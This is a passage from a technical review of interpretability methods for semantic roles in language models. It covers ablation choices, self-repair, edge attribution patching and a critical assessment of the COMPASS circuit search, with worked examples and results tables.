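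That figure depends on the length of the remaining part, a vector that Wu and colleagues leave shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the swapping formula requires, gives neuron values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because its connected part lies along the same line. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the three neurons can exchange their functions.

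Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the evidence from GPT-2 Small. Swapping along the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 70% in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, Makelov and colleagues' measure would count this as a 50% effect, even though the answer stayed the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without being able to change the answer alone.

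Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained on one pair may just learn to produce the other fact's answer. To avoid this problem with roles, researchers would need to train the direction on many nouns and test it on new ones.

Both sides found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that changes most answers, so a search for a role direction should start there. If a direction inside a feed-forward layer also seems to work, the researcher should swap the whole layer's activation as well. If that swap has no effect, the direction may be changing the answer in a way the model does not normally use.

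## Ablating neurons and attention heads

Unlike the edits in the last section, ablation doesn't require a direction. Researchers switch off a neuron or an attention head and measure how much worse the model becomes at a task. If accuracy on "Who pushed someone?" falls, the component seems to matter for semantic roles. How reliable this inference is depends on what replaces the component's output and how later components behave without it.

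### What to put in the component's place

Over a set of reference sentences, a component's output on sentence *x* is an average plus a deviation:

*o*(*x*) = μ + δ(*x*)

The output of a neuron or attention head on a sentence *x* can be written as μ + δ(*x*), where μ is its mean output and δ(*x*) is the deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(*x*), as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out. Resample ablation replaces the output with the one from another sentence *x*′, which is μ + δ(*x*′).

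Zero is the easiest value to use, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, because nothing in training makes zero a neutral state. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all replacement values on one scale:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

Here *a* is the component's value in a sentence, *a*′ is its value in a partner sentence with the opposite answer, *m* is the midpoint of the two, and *v* is the replacement. Setting λ to 1 keeps the normal signal, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the partner's signal. For example, a neuron might have the value 3 when the teacher is the agent and 1 when the pilot is.

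| Replacement | Value | λ when the teacher is the agent | λ when the pilot is the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of both sentences | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the partner sentence | 1 or 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation more than reverses this neuron's signal in one sentence and doubles it in the other, instead of removing it.

Mean ablation removes role information if the reference sentences contain both role assignments equally often. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position, which matters for roles because the same position should hold the same kind of word in every sentence. The paper also tests replacing activations with a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss.

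Resampling uses values that the component actually produces, but a single draw is unreliable. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and still found large differences between draws. In a balanced set of role sentences, about half of the draws will have the same role assignment as the original sentence, so they will leave the signal in place.

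*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation was so disruptive that its reduced models had to keep more components to perform well. *Thinking Sparks!*, however, reports that the forms of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished between groups of heads. For studying semantic roles, a sensible default is to replace activations with their mean over a balanced set of examples, then check the results with resampling ablation.

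### Removing a head or blocking one link

Removing a whole head removes everything it does, including functions unrelated to semantic roles. A narrower test blocks only the head's attention from one word to another by setting that attention score to minus infinity before softmax. The corresponding weight becomes zero, and the first word's other attention weights in that head grow so that they still add up to 1.

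Blocking one attention link increases the weights on the others, which can make a fall in accuracy hard to interpret. In the invented map for "The pilot was pushed by the teacher", the verb gives 0.55 of its attention to the agent, "teacher", and 0.10 to the patient, "pilot". Blocking the link to "teacher" raises the weight on "pilot" to 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.22. Accuracy could then fall because the head lost information from the agent or because it took in more from the patient. Subtracting the link's contribution from the head's output, without rescaling the other links, would separate these two effects.

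Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, provide a good template for such a test. They asked models, for example, whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a Caucasian American presenter for a talk on Feng Shui, or whether either would do. They measured how far including the culturally related person moved a model away from "either". They then blocked the attention links from that person to the cultural item in two or three heads per model, which weakened the effect by 9% to 23% in eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

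In the four instruction-tuned models, blocking the same heads' links from the unrelated person strengthened the effect by 5% to 6%. Blocking the original links in random heads from the same layers, 100 times per model, never matched the effect of the selected heads. A role study could copy this design by blocking the link from the final "The" to the agent, then the link to the patient, and then the link to the agent in random heads.

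*Start Making Sense(s)* uses a third option, which sets a head's query and key weights to zero. Bias terms aside, this makes all match scores equal, so the head still moves information but no longer selects where it comes from.

### Controls, and four heads that share a task

An ablation needs at least three controls. Removing the same number of random components from the same layers shows how much damage any such removal does. Testing the model on an unrelated task, such as naming the verb, shows whether the damage is specific to roles. Measuring the model's loss on ordinary text shows whether it can still predict language.

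Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, studied a different task, in which a model with 51 million parameters had to repeat a code word from a text it had read earlier. Xu chose four heads in the first layer (layer 0) because their outputs became much more varied as the model learned the task, and then zeroed them.

| Heads removed from layer 0 | Accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
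| Head 3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| Heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 | 3.963 |

The four separate drops add up to 0.366, but removing the heads together lowers accuracy by 0.692, nearly twice as much. Someone who had tested only head 3 would have concluded that it was unimportant. Removing four other heads raised the loss almost as much but left accuracy intact, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop.

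Random removals are sometimes more harmful. Xu tested how well a model with 124 million parameters could continue a repeated pair of tokens. Removing six chosen heads cut accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, but removing random heads from the same layers cut it to 10.6%. More than a third of the drop was therefore not specific to the chosen heads.

Randomly chosen control heads should match the ablated heads in layer as well as number. In a second training run of the small model, the heads that Xu identified were in layers 6 and 7. Removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of layer 0 still lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.251, which Xu reads as evidence that both runs use them. But the random heads in that comparison came from layers 6 and 7, so removing any four heads from layer 0 might have lowered accuracy in this run.

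### Neurons selected for agents and times

The most direct ablations of semantic roles are in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, by Griffiths and Musolesi. They ran principal component analysis on the feed-forward activations of their four small models and kept the components whose average value differed significantly between roles (p < 0.0001). From each component they took the five neurons with the largest weights, up to 20 per layer. In the model with 3.2 million transformer parameters, the most selective agent neuron was on average 40.7 times as active for agents as for all roles together.

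They then set the weights of one role's neurons to zero, fine-tuned the model on questions about roles, and scored it on questions about that role. Removing the agent neurons changed the agent score by −2.9, −1.9, +1.9 and +14.4 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. Removing the time neurons lowered the time score in every model, by 2.4 to 4.9 points. Removing the location or manner neurons made little or no difference to the score for that role.

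Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons help small models and interfere in larger ones, while time neurons matter at every size. The published percentages fit whole numbers of right answers in a set of 500 questions, 104 of them about agents and 41 about times. Written as counts, the results are much less impressive:

| Right answers | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
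| Agent questions, before and after removing agent neurons | 3 → 0 | 14 → 12 | 13 → 15 | 10 → 25 |
| Time questions, before and after removing time neurons | 2 → 1 | 6 → 4 | 10 → 9 | 5 → 3 |

The "consistent" time effect amounts to one or two answers per model, and three of the four agent changes amount to two or three. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, and another run could easily differ by that much.

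Only the gain of 15 answers looks too large to come from chance variation among the questions, but there are other reasons to doubt it. Before ablation, overall scores on these 500 questions ranged from 2.2% to 7.6%, compared with 45% to 66% for full fine-tuning in the main experiment. The largest model scored 5.4%, so it could hardly do the task, and almost any change that helped its fine-tuning might have raised the score.

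The gain also extended to roles other than agent. Removing the agent neurons from the largest model raised the number of right answers by 29, 14 of them about other roles. Removing its manner neurons raised the number by 23, with only one of those answers about manner. This pattern points more to a general effect on training, or ordinary variation between runs, than to interference from agent neurons. A control with random neurons would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports such controls only for other models.

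Fine-tuning after the ablation also changes what the experiment tests, because the remaining neurons can learn to replace the ablated ones. The experiment then tests whether the model needs the ablated neurons to learn the task, not whether it uses them. Performance may drop only slightly even if the model relied heavily on those neurons before fine-tuning.

### The replications on GPT-2 and Pythia

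The replications avoid this problem. Griffiths and Musolesi kept GPT-2 and Pythia frozen, trained only the classifier that picks out answers, and then removed the neurons without further training. They repeated each test with five random seeds.

| Model | Agent score without agent neurons | Agent score without random neurons | Time score without time neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
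| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −3.9 ± 1.6 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 | |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 | |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.9 |

The 8 to 9 point losses in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M are the paper's best evidence that the selected neurons matter for agents. In the larger models of each family, the effect shrinks to about zero but does not reverse, although the paper says in places that the reversal replicates. The time effect is missing in GPT-2 Small.

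Model size alone does not explain when the effect disappears, since it is strong in GPT-2 Small and nearly absent in the much smaller custom model with 18.9 million parameters. Part of the decline may come from the method, which ablates at most 20 neurons per layer. That is up to 4% of a layer in the smallest custom model, but only 0.5% in GPT-2 Medium.

It is also unclear what the neurons in GPT-2 Small contribute. Like the agent clusters in the activation plots, they may reflect the question word, animacy or an early position instead of the agent role. Asking about the patients of reversible sentences after the same ablation would show whether the damage is specific to agents.

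In a coarser experiment, Griffiths and Musolesi zeroed each attention layer and each feed-forward layer, one at a time. The number of layers that accounted for 80% of the total effect on agent scores rose from 2.3 of 4 in the smallest model (58%) to 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium (44%). They take the higher number as a sign that larger models spread role information more widely, but as a share of all layers, the effect is, if anything, slightly more concentrated in the larger model.

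### Redundancy and self-repair

Removing a component can do no harm even when that component contributes to the answer. One reason is redundancy, where several components always do the same work. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time in 2019 and found that most mattered little. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, removing the heads that seemed to settle the meaning of ambiguous words did about 30 times as much damage in Pythia-14M as in Pythia-410M. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and the paper suggests that their functions overlap.

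The other reason is self-repair, where later components change their output after the ablation and partly compensate for it. McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less.

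Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text. They measure

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit. If a head adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before.

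Some of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the output, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. When nothing else changes,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 10 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale has hidden 38% of the head's effect. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, and removing a helpful head appears to help.

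Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, resampling gave a ratio above 1 on 91% of the tokens they examined, compared with 99% for mean ablation and 100% for zero ablation. They therefore advise either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisor at its original value. Rescaling multiplies a logit difference without changing its sign, so it cannot by itself switch the answer from "teacher" to "pilot".

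### Counterweights and backups

Later components can also seem to repair a loss if they had been partly cancelling the removed component's effect. Suppose one head adds 1 to the logit of "teacher" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification to two heads that normally lower the correct name's logit.

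Ahmad and colleagues argue that such opposition is the general explanation. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, changed the one or two neurons that contributed most, and measured later components at different values of λ. Between −1 and 1, a later component's contribution was close to a straight line:

contribution = *b* + γλ

A negative γ means that the component opposes the signal in the normal model and stops opposing it when the signal disappears. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The straight line suggests that these components are not backups that switch on only when the signal is removed. But the team chose the 81 components because their outputs favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, and tested only one task, so the proportions may not hold for semantic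 roles.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes backup heads as dormant until the main heads fail. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three main heads that copy the right name changed that name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing those three and eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea of dormant backups, but their straight line fitted only seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit, so it may not cover every case.

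Both accounts imply that testing components one at a time is not enough. To find backups, Gong and colleagues calculate for every other head

growth = effect of removing it after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it alone

This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the usual methods that use only the intact model. Starting instead by removing three unrelated heads, whose removal did similar damage, gave a figure of 40%, so the method depends on starting with the right heads. No one has yet established which heads those are for semantic roles.

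### The agent heads in BERT

The obvious heads to ablate in BERT are those whose attention follows agents, especially head 5 in layer 11. No published study seems to have removed these heads, or the two that Kovaleva and colleagues linked to semantic frames, and then tested the model on semantic roles.

The experiment would take little compute. BERT could fill the gap in "The pilot was pushed by the teacher. The one who pushed someone was the ___", with and without the head. The controls would be removing other heads in layer 11, testing the matching question about the patient, and measuring BERT's general accuracy on missing words. Several heads distinguish the roles, so the test should also remove them all together.

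Blocking only the link from the verb to the agent would be a poor test, because it changes the vector at the verb, but the answer appears at the gap. If layer 11 is the last layer, the change cannot reach the gap. Removing the head's output at the gap avoids this problem.

### Reading a null result, a drop and an improvement

If ablating a component changes nothing, the model can do without it while the other components are intact, but it may still use the component when it is present. This null result is more informative if the researcher also removes the likely substitutes, holds the final rescaling fixed, and shows that the same method can detect a component already known to matter.

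If ablating a component lowers accuracy on a task more than ablating random components from the same layers, and performance on other tasks holds up, that is evidence that the component matters for the task. The drop in accuracy does not show what the component contributes. For example, ablating a head that carries the word "teacher" to the answer, whatever the teacher's role, would also lower accuracy on agent questions. Replacing the fillers and swapping their roles can distinguish that head from one that selects the agent.

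An improvement after ablation is the hardest result to interpret. The component may really work against the right answer, as counterweights do. But removing it may also have rescaled the other contributions, or setting it to zero may have strengthened the signal, as in the sentence with the pilot as agent. If the model was retrained, the improvement may come from a luckier run. Repeating the ablation with a balanced mean, a frozen divisor and several seeds would help rule out these alternatives. Until someone does that for the largest custom model, its 14.4-point gain is weak evidence that agent neurons interfere with anything.

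## Searching for a complete role circuit

Ablation tests components that a researcher already suspects are involved, whereas a circuit search scores every connection in the model and keeps the strongest, to try to find the whole route from the words of a sentence to an answer that depends on roles. Aljaafari and colleagues designed such a search for semantic roles, called COMPASS. It is the most direct attempt so far to find role circuits, but its evidence is weaker than it appears from its headline figures.

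### Scoring every connection

The search treats a model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the output. An edge runs from each node to the later ones, because the residual stream carries each component's output to everything that follows. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). Exact patching would need a separate run of the model for each edge.

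Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. Like exact patching, it needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every node *u*, which is *z*ᵤ on the clean prompt and *z*′ᵤ on the corrupted one.
2. Subtract to get the activation difference, *z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ.
3. Choose a loss *L*, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed, and compute its gradient at the input of every node *v* on the clean prompt.
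4. Multiply the two to score each edge:

score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*L*

5. Average the scores over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges by absolute score, and keep those above a cut-off.

The first three steps take two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has.

Step 3 can fail because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the activation on an edge is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference equals the activation up to a ceiling of 2. Corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0. But at an activation of 4, the logit difference is already at its ceiling, so the gradient is zero and EAP scores the edge as irrelevant.

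Hanna and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. With *x* and *x*′ as the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, the EAP-IG score is

score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵥ*L*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′))

where *k* runs from 1 to *m*, usually 5. If the activation in the example moves in step with the blend, its five values are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradients of the logit difference there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.4. Multiplying by the activation difference of −4 gives an estimated change of −1.6, which is close to the true −2.

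The cut-off can be a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges. Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search, which builds the circuit step by step, gave more faithful circuits than taking those edges. They also removed nodes that had no incoming or no outgoing edges. On subject–verb agreement, this pruning emptied the plain EAP circuits with 100 and 200 edges.

### What the approximation gains and loses

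The gain is speed. Aljaafari and colleagues needed only about five minutes per role to score Pythia-1B at many points in its training.

EAP is less accurate than real patching. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared the two in a small model that completes Python documentation. EAP scores matched the real effects weakly (R² of 0.27) and overestimated them by about a factor of two. Overall, EAP still recovered circuits that researchers had worked out by hand better than an automated search based on real patching did. The paper suggests using EAP to discard most edges and then patching the remaining ones.

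EAP-IG does better than EAP. Across six tasks in GPT-2 Small, its scores correlated above 0.8 with those from real patching, although its total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's. Circuits found with either approximation can still reproduce much less of the model's behaviour. On indirect object identification, circuits based on real patching soon reproduced over 80% of it, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% when the researchers used the logit difference.

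Both methods share two limits with exact patching. They score edges one at a time, so they can miss components that can compensate for each other. They also give a score of zero to any edge whose activation is the same in both prompts, so a search that uses only role swaps would leave out a head that only detects passives.

### Faithfulness

A ranked list of edges becomes evidence only when someone tests whether the chosen edges are enough. The standard test keeps clean activations on the circuit's edges and replaces those on all other edges with activations from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is then

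*F* = (*M*(circuit) − *M*(none)) / (*M*(full) − *M*(none))

where *M* is the measure of performance, such as the logit difference, *M*(full) is its value in the intact model, and *M*(none) is its value when every edge is corrupted. This is the restoration score from patching, applied to a whole circuit. If the intact model has a logit difference of +3 and the fully corrupted one −2, a circuit that reaches +2 has a faithfulness of 0.8.

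A circuit can also score above 1. If it omits heads that work against the right answer, the logit difference may rise to +4, giving a faithfulness of 1.2. Whether this is good depends on the purpose, so *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, uses two measures. Both are based on a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. CPR is the area under this curve, so it rewards scores above 1. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises a score of 1.2 as much as one of 0.8.

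The choice of metric can reverse a ranking of search methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own search with Matryoshka Attribution, which scored best on CPR, a measure of faithfulness, and worst on CMD. Much of Matryoshka Attribution's advantage on CPR came from circuits that outperformed the full model. CMD is the better metric for studying how a model assigns roles, because heads that oppose the right answer are part of the mechanism.

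A circuit can have high faithfulness without being specific to its task. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other gems", had a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming a capital city's country. The capital-city circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on naming a category, although the overlap between the two sets of nodes is the same in both directions. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped. A study of roles should therefore run the agent circuit on questions about patients and on questions unrelated to roles.

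### How COMPASS searches for roles

Aljaafari and colleagues described COMPASS in full in a preprint dated January 2026. The abstract of the July 2026 version in the Findings of ACL gives the same main figures. The researchers studied Pythia models with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion.

Their prompts differ only in a preposition:

- "The courier delivered the package to the", which the model should complete with a goal, such as "office"
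- "The courier delivered the package with the", which it should complete with an instrument, such as "truck"

The eight roles are beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, location, time and topic. For each role, the team ran EAP-IG with five blends, kept the 200 edges with the largest absolute scores, and repeated this at checkpoints throughout training.

The table shows their results for Pythia-1B. A node's share of attribution is based on the absolute scores of the edges attached to it. The head counts cover the strongest part of each final circuit, which has 18 to 22 nodes. A circuit counts as stable once its top 20 nodes stop changing much between checkpoints. Training lasted 143,000 steps.

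| Role | Share of attribution in the top 20 nodes | Attention heads | "Indispensable" from step | Stable from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | 90.6% | 6 | Never | 50,000 |
| Instrument | 91.7% | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| Location | 89.7% | 4 | 128 | 128 |
| Time | 91.0% | 7 | 512 | 5,000 |
| Goal | 93.1% | 3 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Path | 88.9% | 2 | 64 | 1,000 |
| Source | 91.7% | 5 | 512 | 5,000 |
| Topic | 90.8% | 4 | 512 | 5,000 |

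Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that role circuits are compact, differ between roles, form gradually and partly carry over between models. Each conclusion depends on a choice in the method.

### What the 90% is a share of

According to the published abstract, role circuits hold 89–92% of attribution within 28 nodes. The preprint computes this share within the circuit, after discarding all but 200 edges, so it is not a share of the whole model's attribution. Every final circuit has fewer than 40 nodes. In Pythia-1B, the circuits for the first four roles in the table have 31 to 36, so the top 20 nodes would hold 56% to 65% even if all nodes mattered equally. A share of 90% therefore shows some concentration, but far less than the same share of the whole model's attribution would. It would be more useful to know how much of the whole model's attribution the 200 edges hold.

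The share of edges covered by the same 200-edge cut-off also varies widely between models. Under the counting method that gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 Small, 200 edges are about 18% of the total in Pythia-14M, 0.7% in Pythia-1B, and less than 0.1% in Pythia-410M and the Llama model.

Another reason for caution about the smallest model's figures is that the preprint lists identical shares for Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M for two roles, including 83.3% in the top 20 nodes for instruments. In another of its tables, 17 nodes hold 95% for instruments in Pythia-14M, so at least one figure must be wrong.

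Faithfulness is a better measure of how complete the circuits are. For Pythia-1B at the end of training, the preprint's figures imply a faithfulness of about 0.64 for instruments and 0.78 for locations. Both circuits are well short of complete, and their faithfulness is below the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues aimed for. One reason may be the choice to keep the top 200 edges instead of using a greedy search.

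### Prepositions and participants

The eight roles in COMPASS do not include agent or patient. In both prompts of a pair, the courier is the agent and the package is the thing moved, so COMPASS does not test whether the model represents who did what to whom.

The task may not require semantic roles at all. Each role has its own list of fillers, such as "hammer", "knife" and "drill" for instruments. A model that had only learned to follow "with the" with a tool could therefore choose correctly between the two kinds of filler, whatever the verb. The templates also produce sentences such as "The driver sent the wall about the", where the right answer is "plan" but it is hard to say what event the role would belong to.

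The prompts also limit which edges the search can find. All four models process text from left to right, and the two prompts are identical up to the preposition, so every activation at "courier", "delivered" and "package" is the same in both. Because the activation difference there is zero, only activations at the last two words can contribute to the scores. COMPASS therefore cannot detect anything a model might compute about the participants while processing the verb.

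Aljaafari and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the circuits simply link a preposition to a set of nouns. In Pythia-1B, they replaced "in the" with "at the" or "near the" for locations, and "with the" with "using the" or "by the" for instruments. They kept only prompts where the model still gave the same answer. The faithfulness of the original circuits barely changed, rising by 0.021 for instruments and falling by 0.053 for locations. They take this as evidence that the circuits represent roles rather than particular phrases.

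The test shows that the circuits are not tied to one preposition. But "using the" is as strong a cue to tools as "with the", so a model that had learned several such links would also pass. The test was also easier to pass because it used only paraphrases that left the answer unchanged. The team planned to compare the top 20 nodes before and after paraphrasing, but reported only faithfulness and the share of attribution in the top 20, and that share can stay the same even if the nodes change.

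A harder test would keep the preposition and change the role. "The worker opened the box with the" calls for an instrument, while "The worker ate lunch with the" can be followed by a companion. The preprint notes that "with" has both uses. A circuit that represents instruments should respond to this difference.

### Indispensable before training

According to the preprint, the instrument circuit in Pythia-14M and the goal circuit in Pythia-1B are both indispensable at step 0. The weights are still random at that point, so the criterion must be measuring something other than a learned role.

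The preprint has no single criterion. It describes indispensability in four ways:

| Part of the preprint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Main results | Faithfulness rises above a threshold, the mean plus one standard deviation |
| List of settings | The circuit scores below the full model at two or more checkpoints in a row |
| Definitions of measures | Removing the circuit causes a statistically significant drop that lasts for at least two more checkpoints |
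| Summary of the algorithm | The full model beats the circuit by more than a set margin at two or more checkpoints |

Only the condition about removing the circuit tests whether the model needs it. High faithfulness shows that the circuit is nearly sufficient. The two comparisons with the full model are stranger, because the preprint defines the circuit's score as performance with only the circuit's edges active. Under that definition, a circuit qualifies as "indispensable" by doing worse than the full model, as almost any incomplete circuit would.

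The early dates are also hard to believe for Pythia-1B, where seven of the eight roles count as indispensable by step 512. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports that neither this model nor any of ten training runs of Pythia-410M had reached 2% accuracy on subject–verb agreement by that step. The models always assigned the singular verb a higher probability. Continuing "with the" is a different task and may be easier, since it can depend on the last two words alone. But a paper that claims a model needs a circuit at step 32 should also report the model's accuracy at that step.

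Low accuracy could also explain some of the unstable faithfulness that Aljaafari and colleagues report. The instrument circuit began with high faithfulness, dropped sharply and then levelled off, while the beneficiary circuit peaked at step 50,000, fell and partly recovered. They conclude that a circuit can be in place before the model uses it. But their faithfulness formula divides by the difference in accuracy between the full model and the model with no active edges. Early in training this difference is probably close to zero, so a few lucky answers could change the ratio a lot. This explains the peak at step 50,000 less well.

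The order of events in the larger model doesn't support their conclusion either. In Pythia-1B, every role with a date for both events became "indispensable" before its circuit was stable, or at the same checkpoint. The reverse order appears in Pythia-14M, where the location, goal and time circuits were stable by step 512 and became "indispensable" at steps 1,000, 5,000 and 71,000, respectively.

Their claim that circuits form gradually is plausible, since the size and density of the circuits mostly changed smoothly, but their statistical argument for it is poor. They fitted two straight lines to the share of attribution in the top nodes to find the step where the slope changed, and took the very large uncertainty in that step to rule out a sudden change. Wide intervals only mean that the data cannot show when a change happened. For instruments, the best estimate was step 50,000, outside its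 own 95% interval of 128 to 10,000.

### Similar parts in different models

Between pairs of models, the top 30 nodes overlapped by 24% to 51% and the top edges by 11% to 17%. Overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models reuse similar components but connect them differently.

The highest figure, 51%, is for Pythia-1B and the Llama model, or about 20 shared nodes out of 30. The comparison seems to match nodes by layer and head number. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models. Feed-forward blocks are easier to match because each layer has only one. Both models have 16 of these blocks, which together with the input and output could account for 18 of the 20 shared nodes. If so, most of the overlap reflects the shape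 of the two models and the general importance of feed-forward blocks.

The comparison with Pythia-14M is even less informative. That model has only 24 heads and 6 feed-forward layers, so its "top 30" is nearly the whole model.

The same problem affects the claim that each role has its own circuit. The preprint's final circuits for instruments and locations in Pythia-1B each have 20 nodes, 4 of which are heads. The other 16 must come from the 16 feed-forward layers, the input and the output, so the two circuits share at least 14 of these 18 nodes. They also share two heads, so their overlap (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit) is at least 67%. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that roles use largely distinct components, although the direct comparison between roles may have used a different cut-off.

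*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found the same pattern in other tasks. It used EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks, including addition and indirect object identification, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each task's circuit was consistent, with most of the same heads and feed-forward layers recurring across examples. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. In the two Gemma 2 models, over 93% of the circuit nodes were feed-forward layers.

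Circuits made of individual neurons, by contrast, were much more specific, but typically only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit belonged to the task's common set. Researchers searching for role circuits would have to report both specificity and recurrence, since a circuit that recurs in every sentence may be one that the model needs for everything.

### How well such searches recover a known circuit

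Nobody knows the true circuit for semantic roles in any language model, so the accuracy of these searches has to be tested on cases where the circuit is known. *MIB* trained a model to carry out indirect object identification through a circuit chosen in advance, then measured how well each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

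The table also gives CMD for two ordinary models on the same task, where 0 is best. All methods used activations from alternative prompts.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
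| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

COMPASS uses the version that blends inputs. On the known circuit, this version ranked a true edge above a false one 71% of the time, slightly less often than plain EAP. When true edges are rare, such a ranking can still put many false ones near the top. For ordinary models, the same method produced circuits that closely matched the full model's behaviour, but a circuit that does so is not necessarily the one the model uses.

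Exact patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The known circuit belongs to a single artificially trained model, so the methods may not rank in exactly the same order elsewhere.

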